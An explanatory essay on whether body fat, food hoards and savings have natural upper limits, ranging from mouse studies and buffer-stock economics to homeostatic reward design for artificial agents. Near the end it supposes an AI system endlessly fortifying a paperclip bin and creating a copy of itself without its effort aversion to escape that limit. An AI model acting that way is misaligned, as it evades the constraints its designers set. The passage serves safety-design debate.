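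The participants also reported no change in how much they ate, but a food questionnaire could easily miss the energy deficit of roughly 250 kcal a day that the fat loss implies. The participants knew which vest they were wearing, so some may have changed their habits. The human evidence for a gravitostat is therefore weak, though the fat loss in both trials is worth explaining.

### Which animals grow fat when food is abundant

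Laboratory mice may be a poor guide to animals in general. *How Much Should We Weigh for a Long and Healthy Life Span?* cites a study in which wild mice, after four generations in a laboratory with unlimited food, still ate less than several laboratory strains. Breeders may have selected for large appetites without intending to.

Wild baboons with easy access to plenty of food averaged 23.2% body fat, compared with 1.9% in those that foraged in the wild. Captive rhesus monkeys also fatten as adults, with males reaching about 30% fat. *Approaches and methods to study wildlife cancer* reports that many wild animals living close to people have become heavier in recent decades. These findings agree with the feeding studies described earlier, in which wild mammals given extra food usually gained weight.

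But many animals do not become fatter in captivity. *Metabolic acclimation to captivity in highveld mole-rats* (2026) reports that newly captured animals rose above their original weight in only 6 of 36 studies. *Chronic captivity stress in wild animals is highly species-specific* reports that Columbian ground squirrels gained weight within 13 days, while vervet monkeys did not change weight over eight months, nor did curve-billed thrashers, a desert songbird, over 80 days. Stress may have held some animals' weight down, and the squirrels may have been fattening for hibernation, so neither result tests appetite alone.

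Even among animals that have lived in zoos for years, closely related species differ in how readily they become overweight. According to *Large Lemurs*, black lemurs and blue-eyed black lemurs are typically overweight in captivity, while red-bellied lemurs and black-and-white ruffed lemurs usually have a healthy weight. Digestion does not seem to explain such differences. *No systematic difference in obesity susceptibility between two groups of zoo primates* (2026) compared lemurs with colobine monkeys, which ferment their food in a different part of the gut, and found neither group consistently more prone to obesity.

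The kind of food matters as well as the amount. *Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations* (2026) confirms that many zoo apes are overweight and notes that zoos have traditionally fed them cereals, cultivated fruit and dairy products. Wild apes eat much more fibre and less sugar and starch. An ape might stop eating at a healthy weight if it had unlimited leaves, but might keep eating if it had unlimited bananas and bread.

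### Weak, variable or absent

The experiments on mice are strong evidence that there is an upper control on body fat. Overfed mice stopped eating entirely while food was available, which meets the stopping test, and they quickly returned to their earlier weight. Because they stopped entirely, the control seems weak only in its response to leptin.

An upper limit that varies between individuals fits the evidence better, especially if a rich diet can raise it. It would explain why mouse strains and lemur species differ so much on similar diets, and why obese mice defend an obese weight. It also agrees with Speakman's dual intervention point model, in which the body strongly resists only larger gains. It is the most likely explanation for why people differ widely in how much fat they gain, but nobody has shown that each person has a stable level at which appetite falls.

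Flier and Ahima propose infusing leptin into lean people and into obese people with relatively low leptin, then measuring how much they eat. This would show whether some people stay lean because they are unusually sensitive to leptin. It would not settle whether people have an upper limit, because the limit could depend on another signal.

A more decisive experiment would change the same people's fat in both directions. Volunteers would lose 3 kg of fat, gain 3 kg and gain 6 kg in random order, returning to their usual weight in between. After each change, they would live in a research centre for several weeks and eat freely from the same menu. Researchers would compare how much the volunteers ate with how much they ate during a period at their usual weight. Measuring weight alone would not be enough, because weight can also fall without people eating less.

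| Upper control of fat | After losing 3 kg | After gaining 3 kg | After gaining 6 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in everyone | Eat much more | Eat slightly less | Eat somewhat less |
| Strong above a level that varies | Eat much more | Some eat much less, others eat as usual | More people eat much less |
| Absent | Eat much more | Eat as usual or more | Eat as usual or more |

Repeating the gains a year later would show whether the same people began eating less at the same level. If nobody ate less even after gaining 6 kg, their limits might be higher, so researchers would need to test larger gains before ruling out an upper control. Including pairs of identical twins would show whether the level runs in families, and repeating the experiment with a plainer menu would test whether it depends on the food.

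## Whether saving and wealth have a satiation point

An overfed mouse stops eating because some signal in its body suppresses its appetite. Money in a bank account produces no such signal. It has no weight, it doesn't rot, and its owner can exchange it for almost anything. Any upper limit on savings must come from people's plans, preferences or circumstances.

### Why money might remove the limit

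Aristotle argued in the first book of the *Politics* that there are two ways of getting wealth, only one of which has a limit. The first is to get the food, tools and other goods a household needs, and it needs only so many of them. The second grew out of trade. People first bartered their surplus for what they lacked, and stopped when they had enough. As they traded over longer distances, they began to use metal as money because it was easy to carry. Some people then began trading to make more money.

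Aristotle explained the difference in terms of means and ends. A doctor wants as much health as possible for a patient but uses only as much medicine as health requires. A household manager likewise uses wealth as a means and wants only as much as the household needs, but someone who pursues wealth for its own sake has no such limit. He thought people easily slip from one attitude into the other because both involve the same money. He also blamed unlimited desires, which make people want unlimited means of satisfying them.

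The English philosopher John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* of 1689, emphasised spoilage instead. He argued that before money existed, people had a right to as much as they could use before it spoiled, and that gathering more was foolish as well as dishonest. But a man could trade plums that would rot in a week for nuts that would last a year, and trade the nuts for a piece of metal he could keep all his life. Locke imagined an island with a hundred families, plenty of land, and nothing both durable and scarce enough to serve as money. He thought nobody there would have a reason to own more than their family could use.

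The earlier formula for theft from hoards makes Locke's point precise. In that formula, a store levels off at its daily gain divided by the share lost each day (A/λ). Someone who adds one plum a day and loses a seventh of the plums each day will never have more than 7. If they add one nut a day and lose 1 in 365 each day, the limit is 365. With metal the loss is practically zero, so the store can grow for as long as its owner adds to it.

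Locke shows how money removes an outside limit on how much people store, but not why anyone would keep adding to it. Aristotle answers that money can become a goal in itself. Economists have developed another explanation, in which people save because the future is uncertain and can still have enough.

### Storing food in human societies

Some societies store very little. In 1982, the anthropologist James Woodburn distinguished hunter-gatherers who eat most of their food soon after getting it from those who store it or invest work in future returns. The Hadza of Tanzania belong to the first group. They expect anyone with a large supply of meat to share it, so a person who tried to keep a surplus would soon lose most of it to neighbours, much as a hoarding animal can lose its food to thieves.

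Other hunter-gatherers store food on a large scale. Alain Testart, also in 1982, linked such storage to permanent settlements and social inequality. On the northwest coast of North America, people dried large quantities of salmon and lived in societies with hereditary ranks and slaves, so large stores and inequality can exist without farming or coins. Chiefs there also gained prestige by giving away great amounts of property at feasts called potlatches, which makes it hard to treat their stores simply as insurance against hunger.

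Farmers harvest cereals at one time of year and can store the grain for months. They can leave many root crops in the ground until they need them, but the roots often rot quickly once dug up. In *The Origin of the State* (2022), Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali found that societies relying on cereals tended to have more complex hierarchies than those relying on roots and tubers. Land productivity had no comparable effect. They argue that rulers and thieves can seize stored grain more easily than roots, so hierarchy developed around taxing and protecting it. On this account, large granaries reflect the power of those who took the grain more than the farmers' wish to accumulate.

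Storability is only one influence on inequality. In 2025, Timothy Kohler and colleagues used the sizes of tens of thousands of excavated houses as an approximate measure of wealth. They linked inequality to larger populations, scarce land and hierarchies of settlements. Land doesn't spoil and a family can keep it for generations, so scarce land could let people accumulate wealth much as metal does in Locke's account.

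### Saving up to a target

*Precautionary saving* is saving done because future income or expenses are uncertain. In 1991, the economist Angus Deaton described impatient people who could not borrow and so saved to protect their spending from temporary falls in income, building up what he called a *buffer stock*. Christopher Carroll later showed that people who can borrow may behave the same way, because anyone who might one day have no income will avoid spending everything.

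*Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) describes a buffer stock as a balance between impatience, which makes people want to spend now, and uncertainty, which makes them want to save. When people have little saved, a bad year would force a painful cut in spending, so the desire to save is stronger. As their savings grow, a bad year matters less and impatience becomes stronger. The target where the two balance is a ratio of resources to income, so a person whose income doubled would eventually want about twice as much saved.

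It is easiest to see why wealth accumulation stops at a finite level in the case of a very rich household. Almost all its spending comes from its wealth, so uncertainty about its wages hardly matters and only impatience remains. Let R be the return on savings, so that R = 1.04 means 4% interest. Let β measure patience, with β = 1 for someone who cares as much about next year as about this year. Let ρ measure how strongly the household dislikes variation in its spending, and let Γ be the growth of its income, so that Γ = 1.03 means 3% a year.

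Without uncertainty, the household makes its spending change each year by a factor of:

(Rβ)^(1/ρ)

To achieve this, it spends a fixed share of its wealth each year and leaves the rest to earn interest. Its wealth then changes by the same factor as its spending. Wealth falls relative to income if:

(Rβ)^(1/ρ) / Γ < 1

With Carroll and Shanker's standard values of R = 1.04, β = 0.96, ρ = 2 and Γ = 1.03, the household spends about 3.9% of its wealth. The remaining 96.1% earns 4% interest, which brings wealth back to 99.9% of its previous level. Income grows by 3% over the same period, so the ratio of wealth to income falls to 97.0% of what it was. A household with this much wealth therefore drifts back towards a target.

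A more patient household with a higher return can accumulate wealth without limit. With R = 1.08 and β = 0.99, it spends about 4.3% of its wealth each year, the remainder grows by 8%, and the ratio of wealth to income rises by a factor of 1.004. No level of wealth is high enough to make the ratio fall, but at this rate it would take about 180 years to double. That is longer than anyone lives, though a family that passes on its wealth might carry out such a plan.

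Interest helps offset the holding cost of savings, which is the spending the household puts off. If the return is high enough, waiting has no net cost and the store has no best size, as in the models of fat storage when the holding cost was zero. Aristotle's particular dislike of lending at interest, in which money produces more money, fits this result well.

### When income itself is uncertain

The condition above leaves out lasting changes in income, such as a promotion or a permanent loss of hours. Carroll and Shanker multiply income each year by a random number ψ whose average is 1. An individual has a target if:

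(Rβ)^(1/ρ) / Γ × (average of 1/ψ) < 1

The average of 1/ψ is more than 1 even though the average of ψ is 1. For example, suppose someone has savings of 100 and an income of 50, so their ratio of savings to income is 2. Their income is equally likely to rise or fall by 20%. If it rises to 60, the ratio becomes 1.67, and if it falls to 40, the ratio becomes 2.5. The average of these is about 2.08, so the expected ratio is higher than 2 even though the person hasn't saved any more.

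For the kind of random change Carroll and Shanker usually assume, the average of 1/ψ is e^(σ²), where σ is roughly the typical yearly change as a fraction of income. The table shows the results of these formulas with ρ = 2.

| Case | R | β | Γ | σ | Ignoring income risk | Adjusted for income risk | Individual target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard values | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.1 | 0.970 | 0.980 | Yes |
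| Riskier income | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.2 | 0.970 | 1.010 | No |
| No income growth | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 1.009 | No |
| Patient, high return | 1.08 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.1 | 1.004 | 1.014 | No |

With the standard values, no finite individual target remains once σ exceeds about 0.17. Carroll and Shanker point out that this happens mainly because very rich households' income might fall, which raises their expected ratio, and not because they have a stronger wish to save. These households need hardly any protection against income risk, so the missing target may not mean that the uncertainty test fails.

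The second and third households still have a limit in another sense, because above a certain level of wealth they expect their total resources to grow more slowly than their income. In a population of such households, total wealth can therefore stay in proportion to total income. This requires only that the unadjusted figure be below 1. A person whose wages collapse may have a very high ratio of wealth to income, but contributes little to the population's total income. Only the patient household in the last row fails both conditions.

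### Do households have a target?

Uncertainty seems to make people save more. Carroll (1992) reports that American consumers wanted to save more, and did so, when fear of unemployment was high or rising, even after adjusting for how much they expected their incomes to grow. But this evidence comes from whole populations over time, and other things change during a recession. Banks may lend less, for example, which would also reduce spending.

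It is harder to say how much wealth this motive explains. In 1998, Carroll and Andrew Samwick estimated that 32 to 50% of the wealth in a sample of American households existed because those households faced more income risk than the safest group. In 2010, Erik Hurst and colleagues pointed out that business owners have both risky incomes and a lot of wealth, which they may hold for reasons other than precaution. Treating business owners separately reduced the estimate to below 10%.

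A more direct test is to compare households above and below their wealth targets. In the buffer-stock model, households should save more when their wealth is below the target and spend more when it is above. Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri (2007), in *Household Saving Behavior*, tested this with Italian surveys from 2002 and 2004, measuring the target by how much people said they wanted to hold for emergencies. In the published version, *A Direct Test of the Buffer-Stock Model of Saving* (2008), they concluded that the data did not support the model, even for the groups most likely to fit it. People may still have had a target, since the amount they stated for emergencies leaves out retirement and other reasons for saving.

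Many people probably use simpler rules than the model assumes. Smith (2026, *Income vs Balance*) found that people tend to judge what they can afford by either their income or their bank balance, and try to spend less than that figure. Smith proposes that people with these two habits accumulate wealth differently.

Whether savings level off can depend on how a person decides what to spend. Suppose someone earns 3,000 a month and always spends 2,900. They save 100 a month whatever is already in the account, so their savings never level off. Someone else with the same income spends 80% of their balance just after payday. If they have 750 left from last month, they have 3,750 on payday, spend 3,000, and are left with 750 again. Their savings stay at a stable level without them choosing it. The figure a banking app displays most prominently could therefore affect whether its users' savings level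 off.

### Does a higher holding cost reduce savings?

A wealth tax raises the cost of holding savings, so it could serve as a version of the cost test. Microeconomic Insights' *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving* describes a study of a Norwegian reform that changed how the tax authorities estimated home values. Similar households on opposite sides of a geographic boundary then faced different wealth taxes. Those with higher taxes increased their net financial saving by 3.76 kroner for each extra krone of tax, enough to pay future wealth taxes as well.

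The Norwegian result fits a target for future wealth better than a wish to have as much as possible. A household that wants a certain amount of wealth at retirement must save more if the tax will take part of it, so saving more does not show that it ignores the tax. A bird may likewise need to store more food when some of it will rot.

The response may differ among very rich people. In 2020, Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues found that wealth taxes in Denmark led people to accumulate less wealth, especially the richest. The two studies covered different households and tax changes, so they do not directly contradict each other. Given both results, though, it is unsafe to assume that everyone responds to the same cost in the same direction.

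Interest rates provide another partial test, since a lower return makes saving less attractive. In Carroll's buffer-stock model, saving hardly responds to the interest rate, because people aim at a target and change their spending little when the return changes. In standard models without such a target, saving responds strongly. A weak response is therefore compatible with a finite target, though it might look like indifference to the return.

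### Why rich people keep saving

If rich people saved only as a precaution, most would have stopped long ago, since few emergencies would cost someone with a billion dollars their livelihood. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000), Carroll argued that neither saving for retirement nor concern for one's descendants explains their behaviour well. He proposed that they pursue wealth as a goal, either for its own sake or because it brings power or status.

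Carroll expressed this by adding a second source of satisfaction to the usual one. If C is spending and W is the wealth that remains, a simplified version is:

satisfaction = C^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ) + (W + g)^(1−α) / (1−α)

The first term is satisfaction from spending, and the second is satisfaction from holding wealth, the economic counterpart of storing as a drive of its own. The positive number g ensures that poor people put spending first. Carroll assumed that α is smaller than ρ, so an extra unit of wealth loses its appeal more slowly than an extra unit of spending. Suppose that ρ is 2, α is very close to 1, and g is 100. Someone with 10 units spends them all. Someone with 320 spends 20 and keeps 300, and someone with 830 spends 30 and keeps 800. Spending still rises, but nearly all of any additional money goes into wealth, and more wealth never becomes worthless.

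Norwegian records provide a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, found that rich households do not actively save a larger share of their income than poorer ones. Their saving rate is higher only when it includes *capital gains*, which are increases in the value of things they already own, such as homes and shares.

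Suppose two households each earn 1 million kroner and put 10% of it into savings. One owns assets worth 1 million and the other owns assets worth 10 million, and all the assets rise in value by 5%. If the gains count as both income and saving, the first household saves about 14% of its income and the second saves 40%. The second household adds four times as much to its wealth, even though both put aside the same amount from their earnings.

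Capital gains alone don't show whether rich people ever have enough. A household with more wealth than its target could spend its gains or stop saving new money, and on average the rich Norwegian households did neither. But selling a home or a family business is inconvenient and may be taxed, so some households may hold more wealth than they would if selling were easy.

A household can also keep saving after reaching its target if the target is a ratio of wealth to income. If income grows by 3% a year, a household with wealth of twice its income must add 6% of its income to its wealth each year to keep that ratio. A household with wealth of twenty times its income must add 60%, including any capital gains. A high saving rate is therefore weak evidence of open-ended accumulation. Better evidence would come from following the same households for decades and checking whether their wealth keeps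 rising faster than their income.

### Heirs, old age and status

If rich people save mainly for their children, those without children should spend more of their wealth in old age. In 1987, Michael Hurd found that retired Americans with and without children ran down their wealth at similar rates. This suggests that leaving money to children was not the main motive for most of them, although childless people may want to leave money to relatives or charities. In 2010, Mariacristina De Nardi and colleagues showed that the risk of living long and facing large medical bills can explain why many old people keep so much of their savings. Saving for these risks is still precautionary, but it cannot easily explain the largest fortunes.

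In a 2007 study of wealthy Americans, Wojciech Kopczuk found that those who had been terminally ill for longer before they died had considerably smaller reported estates, which he attributed mainly to tax planning shortly before death. They evidently cared what happened to their money, but had waited until they fell ill to give it away or protect it from tax. Kopczuk concluded that people care about their heirs and also want to hold on to their wealth while they are alive. The delay is hard to explain if people value wealth only as something to pass on to the next generation, though some may avoid thinking about death.

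Status could remove the limit in a different way. In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two imaginary societies, one where they earned $50,000 and others earned $25,000, and one where they earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income. If people want to be richer than those around them, their target depends on what others have. They cannot all reach it, so the group could go on accumulating even though each person might stop saving if everyone else did.

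### Earning more than one can use

Excessive saving is hard to identify outside a laboratory because almost any amount of money might be useful later. Christopher Hsee and colleagues removed that possibility in a 2013 experiment. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013), participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with an unpleasant noise. Enough presses earned them a chocolate. In a second phase, they could eat the chocolates but knew from the start that they could not take any away.

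| | High earners | Low earners |
|---|---|---|
| Presses needed per chocolate | 20 | 120 |
| Average chocolates earned | 10.7 | 2.5 |
| Approximate presses, from the averages | 214 | 300 |

The high earners ate only 4.3 chocolates on average, which they could have earned with 86 presses, and left about 60% of what they had earned. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that a separate group, asked how many chocolates would satisfy them, most often considered four the best number, so the high earners did not eat too few.

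Hsee and colleagues call this *overearning* and attribute it to mindless accumulation, in which people work until they are tired instead of until they have enough. High earners pressed somewhat less than low earners, but far more than a sixth as much. Everyone eventually stopped, so the accumulation was not open-ended, but when they stopped seems to have depended more on effort than on how many chocolates they had earned.

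Alternatively, the participants may have been hedging, since they could not be certain how many chocolates they would want later and an extra one took little effort to earn. That explanation fits a second experiment less well. Participants earned jokes, which a computer then showed them within three minutes, so earning too many left no time to enjoy each one. The best number was about 6.6. People earned 11.3 on average, but those asked before they began how many they wanted earned only 6.9, close to the best number, and were happier afterwards.

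Another experiment capped some people's earnings at 12 chocolates but let them keep pressing the button. They pressed less and reported being happier than people without a cap, which suggests that the uncapped group was not working for pleasure. Hsee and colleagues speculate that people have kept an automatic habit of accumulating from times when survival depended on it. The experiments do not test that idea, and Hsee does not claim that the results apply directly to real life. People may plan a career much more carefully than a few minutes of earning chocolates.

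### How much money people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. The choices ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the top amount would have made someone the richest person in the world at the time, according to CUSP's later account of the study, *Is modern economics built on a lie?* In 86% of the 33 countries, most people chose $10 million or less.

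A substantial minority, ranging from 8 to 39% across countries, wanted as much money as they could get, and fewer than a quarter of all participants chose $100 billion. People with unlimited wants tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence, which suggests that status is part of the reason. Their share was not related to a country's economic development. If unlimited wants were mainly a response to insecurity, they should probably have been more common in poorer countries, although comparing countries is a crude test.

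The answers are better evidence of what people imagine than of when they would stop accumulating wealth. At a return of 4%, $10 million would provide $400,000 a year, far more than most participants could expect to earn. Very few of them will ever reach their stated limit, and those who do may raise it. A small minority with unlimited wants could also own a large share of total wealth, because they would keep accumulating after everyone else had stopped.

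Some economists responded by citing work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues on American surveys from 1975 to 1991 as evidence that people who satisfy their wants acquire new ones. Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, object that these conclusions relied on highly selective parts of the data, and reanalysed the responses of all 11,865 participants. The two sides are also discussing slightly different claims, since someone could always want another holiday or a better kitchen and still keep a fairly constant amount of savings to pay for them.

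### Hunger and things nobody can eat

Hungry people might acquire more of everything if the brain uses the same system to seek food and other goods. In *Hunger promotes acquisition of nonfood objects* (2015), Alison Jing Xu, Norbert Schwarz and Robert Wyer tested this in five laboratory and field studies. Hungry people took more free binder clips than people who had eaten, but did not like them any better. Hungrier customers leaving a department store had also spent more on things other than food. That result is only a correlation, because the customers chose when to eat and shop. Such choices are less likely to explain the laboratory results.

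Xu and colleagues suggest that hunger makes people think about acquiring things, and that these thoughts then influence unrelated choices. The starving men in Minnesota similarly began collecting kitchen utensils. This effect differs from a general desire for wealth, since people took extra clips without finding them more appealing than usual.

A broader review gives less support to the idea. Jacob Orquin and Robert Kurzban (2016), in *A meta-analysis of blood glucose effects on human decision making*, combined 42 studies. Low blood glucose made people more willing to pay and work for food, but less willing to do either for other things. It also made them more impatient, strongly for food and less so for money. Greater impatience should reduce saving in the buffer-stock model.

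Both findings may be right, because taking a free clip doesn't use up money that could buy food, whereas buying something does. But Xu and colleagues also found that hungrier people acquired more even when they had to pay. Blood glucose is an imperfect measure of hunger, and the meta-analysis included few studies of some kinds of decision. Hunger clearly directs people towards food, but its effect on other goods seems small or dependent on the situation.

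In 1969, Richard Nisbett and David Kanouse found that grocery shoppers of normal weight bought more food when they had not eaten recently, but overweight shoppers did not. A widely reported 2013 study by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink found that hungry shoppers chose more high-calorie food, but the journal retracted it in 2018 because Wansink's university could not confirm the results. Even if hunger makes people buy more food, it cannot explain why people who have not been hungry for years continue to accumulate wealth.

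### Does past deprivation lead to hoarding disorder?

People with *hoarding disorder* find it very hard to discard possessions, whatever they are worth, and the resulting clutter makes their homes hard to use. About 2.5% of people have the disorder, according to a 2019 meta-analysis by Anna Postlethwaite and colleagues. If accumulation were a lasting response to scarcity, people who grew up without enough food, clothing or money would be more likely to develop it.

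The limited evidence does not support a link between hoarding and early material deprivation. In 1993, Randy Frost and Rachel Gross found that people who hoarded were no more likely than others to report material deprivation early in life. In 2011, Danielle Landau and colleagues compared people who hoarded with people who had obsessive-compulsive disorder and with healthy people. Those who hoarded reported more traumatic and stressful events, but not more deprivation.

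Both studies relied on memory, and few of the participants are likely to have lived through anything as severe as a famine, so a link between severe hunger and later hoarding remains possible. Such hoarding would still differ from precautionary saving, because the possessions often have no plausible use in an emergency, and the clutter can block exits or raise the risk of fire.

The disorder also shows that a store can keep growing without a strong drive to acquire things. Many people who hoard buy or collect too much, but the defining symptom is difficulty discarding. By the formula A/λ, someone who brings home one object a day and discards 1% of their possessions each day will level off at 100 objects. If they discard only 0.1%, they will level off at 1,000, and if they discard nothing, their possessions will grow until the house is full.

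## What satiable rewards imply for storing by artificial agents

Researchers can observe what a squirrel or a millionaire does but have to guess what rewards them, so it is hard to tell whether either has a stopping point. An artificial agent's designer chooses its reward, which leaves less to guess. If the designer rewards the agent only for meeting satiable needs, researchers can work out what that reward implies for storing.

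### Reward as the relief of a need

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Standard versions give each outcome a fixed reward, so a pellet of food is worth as much to a full rat as to a hungry one. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin proposed calculating the reward from the animal's internal state instead. They developed the theory further in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

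Each regulated quantity, such as blood glucose or body temperature, has a set point. The *drive*, D, is the distance of the whole internal state from its set points. If hᵢ is the current level of quantity i and hᵢ* is its set point, then:

D = (sum over all i of |hᵢ* − hᵢ|^n)^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how much a large deviation counts compared with a small one. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it causes:

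reward = D before − D after

Suppose a hungry agent starts with a drive of 10. One meal lowers the drive to 4 and a second lowers it to 0, so the rewards are 6 and 4. If the agent then eats a third meal and overshoots the set point, its drive rises to 3 and the reward is −3. The total is:

(10 − 4) + (4 − 0) + (0 − 3) = 10 − 3 = 7

The values in the middle cancel, or *telescope*, leaving the starting drive minus the final drive. The total cannot exceed the starting drive, so eating past the set point adds no reward, and here it subtracts 3. The agent also cannot gain by going hungry to eat again, because it loses as much reward by becoming hungry as it gets back from the next meal.

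The cancellation also causes a problem. An agent that starves for a month and then recovers earns the same total as one that was well fed throughout. Keramati and Gutkin solve this by discounting, which means that a reward t steps in the future counts for only γ^t of its value, where γ is slightly less than 1. They prove that, for an agent that ends at its set point:

discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of later drives

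With γ = 0.9 and a starting drive of 10, an agent that eats its fill immediately earns 10, and one that waits a step earns 9. The behaviour that earns the most discounted reward is therefore also the one that keeps deviations smallest over time. Storing depends on this result, because without discounting, a hoard that spared the agent a month of hunger would add nothing to its total reward, as long as the agent would have survived and recovered without it.

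### What a stored nut is worth

Putting a nut in a hoard does not change the agent's blood glucose or any other internal state, so it earns no immediate reward. If carrying the nut uses energy, the reward is slightly negative. The stored nut is valuable only because it might prevent future deficits.

An agent can learn this value. Keramati and Gutkin explain that learning transfers value from food to things that predict food, such as a light or money, and a full burrow could gain value in the same way. But in their first paper they advise caution in applying the model to money, because no bodily system regulates money.

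Suppose an agent needs one nut a day and has a 50% chance of finding none. Whenever it does find food, it eats enough to return to its set point. Let its drive be the number of nuts it is short, and leave out discounting for simplicity. The Rth nut in the hoard helps only if the first R days all bring nothing. It then makes the deficit one nut smaller on that day and on every later day until the agent finds food. The deficit it can be expected to prevent, added up over the days, is:

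value of the Rth nut = 0.5^R + 0.5^(R+1) + … = 0.5^(R−1)

first four nuts: 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125

The first nut is worth 1 and each later nut is worth half as much as the one before, so the tenth is worth about 0.002 and the twentieth about two millionths. No nut is worth exactly zero, but even an infinite hoard would be worth only 2, twice as much as the first nut.

A satiable reward therefore limits how much a hoard can be worth, but not how many nuts the agent stores. Only the holding cost limits that number, as in the earlier formula for the best store. If the holding cost were equivalent to 0.01 per nut, the agent would stop at seven nuts, and if it were a millionth, the agent would stop at 20.

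The one exception is an agent that knows a shortage can last at most 100 days, for which the 101st nut is worth exactly zero. The same applies to a simulated agent whose world always ends after a fixed number of steps, so it might stop storing for a reason that would not apply outside the simulation.

Keramati and Gutkin also modelled very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward for each portion. If the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, and each portion adds K units to the internal state, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With T = 10 and K = 1, the agent stops 5 units higher. It still stops because each portion past the original set point brings a larger penalty than the last, while the bonus stays the same.

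If a designer gave an agent the same bonus for each nut it added to a hoard, the agent would keep storing nuts for as long as the bonus outweighed the disadvantages of storing another. A fuller hoard does not raise the drive, so its size would not offset the bonus. In the model, this would represent storing as a drive of its own. The designer could restore a limit by giving the hoard a set point too.

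### Anticipation and storing in simulated agents

Simulated agents with homeostatic rewards can learn to act before a deficit appears. Keramati and Gutkin based one simulation on an experiment in which rats received ethanol after a signal. Ethanol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the rats learned to warm themselves at the signal, and the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal.

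The simulated agents received the signal an hour before the ethanol and learned to warm themselves in advance, because this reduced the total deviation that followed. A tit that fattens in the afternoon for the coming night faces a similar problem. But the agents could choose only between one fixed warming response and doing nothing, so the simulation does not show how much an agent would prepare for an uncertain future.

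In another of their simulations, an agent chose between two compartments that provided the same average amount of food, one steadily and the other unpredictably. It learned to prefer the steady one because drive grows faster than the deficit. For example, if the drive is the squared deficit, an agent that is always 2 units short has a drive of 4, while an agent that is 4 units short half the time and not short the rest of the time has an average drive of 8. A store that evened out the supply would therefore be valuable, but this agent had no way to keep one.

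*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) comes closer to external storage. Its agent can pick up food, carry it, and then eat it or pass it to a partner. Each item provides 0.1 units of energy and the agent uses 0.003 per step, so an item lasts about 33 steps. But the agent's food supply has only two states, some or none, so it cannot build up a hoard. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), agents with several needs move around a landscape and absorb whatever resources they find at each location, so they have nothing to carry.

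None of these simulations tests hoarding. Such a test would be much easier to run than the experiments on squirrels and hamsters. Researchers could give an agent an unlimited cache and food that never spoils, then vary the chance of finding food and the penalty for storing each item. Ending each run at a random time would keep the agent from learning when food stops being useful. If the theory is right, the hoard should stop growing at some point whenever storing carries a penalty, and that point should be higher when food is less certain.

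### Would satiable goals prevent extreme behaviour?

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) argues that designers should give artificial agents goals with a target range and penalise them for going above the range as well as below it. An agent with such goals has less to gain from extreme actions. It also has to attend to all its needs, because extra food does not make up for a lack of water. Once every need is within its range, it can rest.

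Pihlakas accepts that this does not cover everything an agent might want. An agent can gather resources ahead of time but must meet many of its needs as they arise. A person can save money for next year, for example, but cannot do next year's sleeping now. He therefore proposes targets for needs and diminishing returns for resources, so that each additional unit of a resource earns less than the one before.

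*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) uses a logarithmic reward of this kind. Under its formula, adding 10 units to a total of 110 earns about 8.7 points, and adding 10 to a total of 1,100 earns about 0.9. The reward for one more unit never reaches zero, and the total reward, unlike the value of the nuts, has no upper limit. Diminishing returns can make an agent switch to something else, but they do not set a level at which it has enough.

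One objection is that even a goal with an exact target can lead to endless effort. Suppose an AI system wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. Once they are there, something might still disturb them, so the system could keep building stronger walls around the bin to make this slightly less likely. Making the system averse to effort might not help, because it could easily create a copy of itself without that aversion and leave the building to the copy.

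Pihlakas replies that the walls are only a means to an end and should also have diminishing returns, so at some point the system would do better to work on its other goals. He denies that the copy would be free, since its maker would be responsible for whatever it did, and he says the copy should also have balanced goals of its own. More generally, he thinks nobody should build a powerful agent with a single goal.

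Each new layer of wall protects the paperclips much as one more nut in a hoard protects an animal against hunger. Pihlakas's reply is convincing if building takes time or materials that the system wants for something else. It does not show that the system would stop if another layer took nothing away from its other goals. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a capable system could ever make that tradeoff negligible.

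### Tests of learning agents

Pihlakas tested several kinds of agent in a simulated world with an open area of five by five squares. In one version, more food was always better. In others, agents had to keep their food, or both food and water, within a range. The table shows average scores when the layout changed between training and testing. DQN and PPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, shown with their simplest networks, and GPT-4o-mini is a small language model from OpenAI.

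| Agent | More food always better | Food within a range | Food and water within ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| PPO | 6.14 | −92.28 | −184.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini did as well as the handwritten rules when more food was always better, but about as badly as random actions when food had to stay within a range. With a fixed layout, DQN's score for food alone improved to −72.91, which was still very poor. Pihlakas ran GPT-4o-mini only once on each task, for budget reasons. The scores also combine penalties for too much and too little, so one cannot tell from a low score alone whether an agent overate.

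Further tests added gold coins, which agents could collect without limit while keeping their food and water in range. Gold earned points directly, so these tests are about balancing goals, not saving for a future need.

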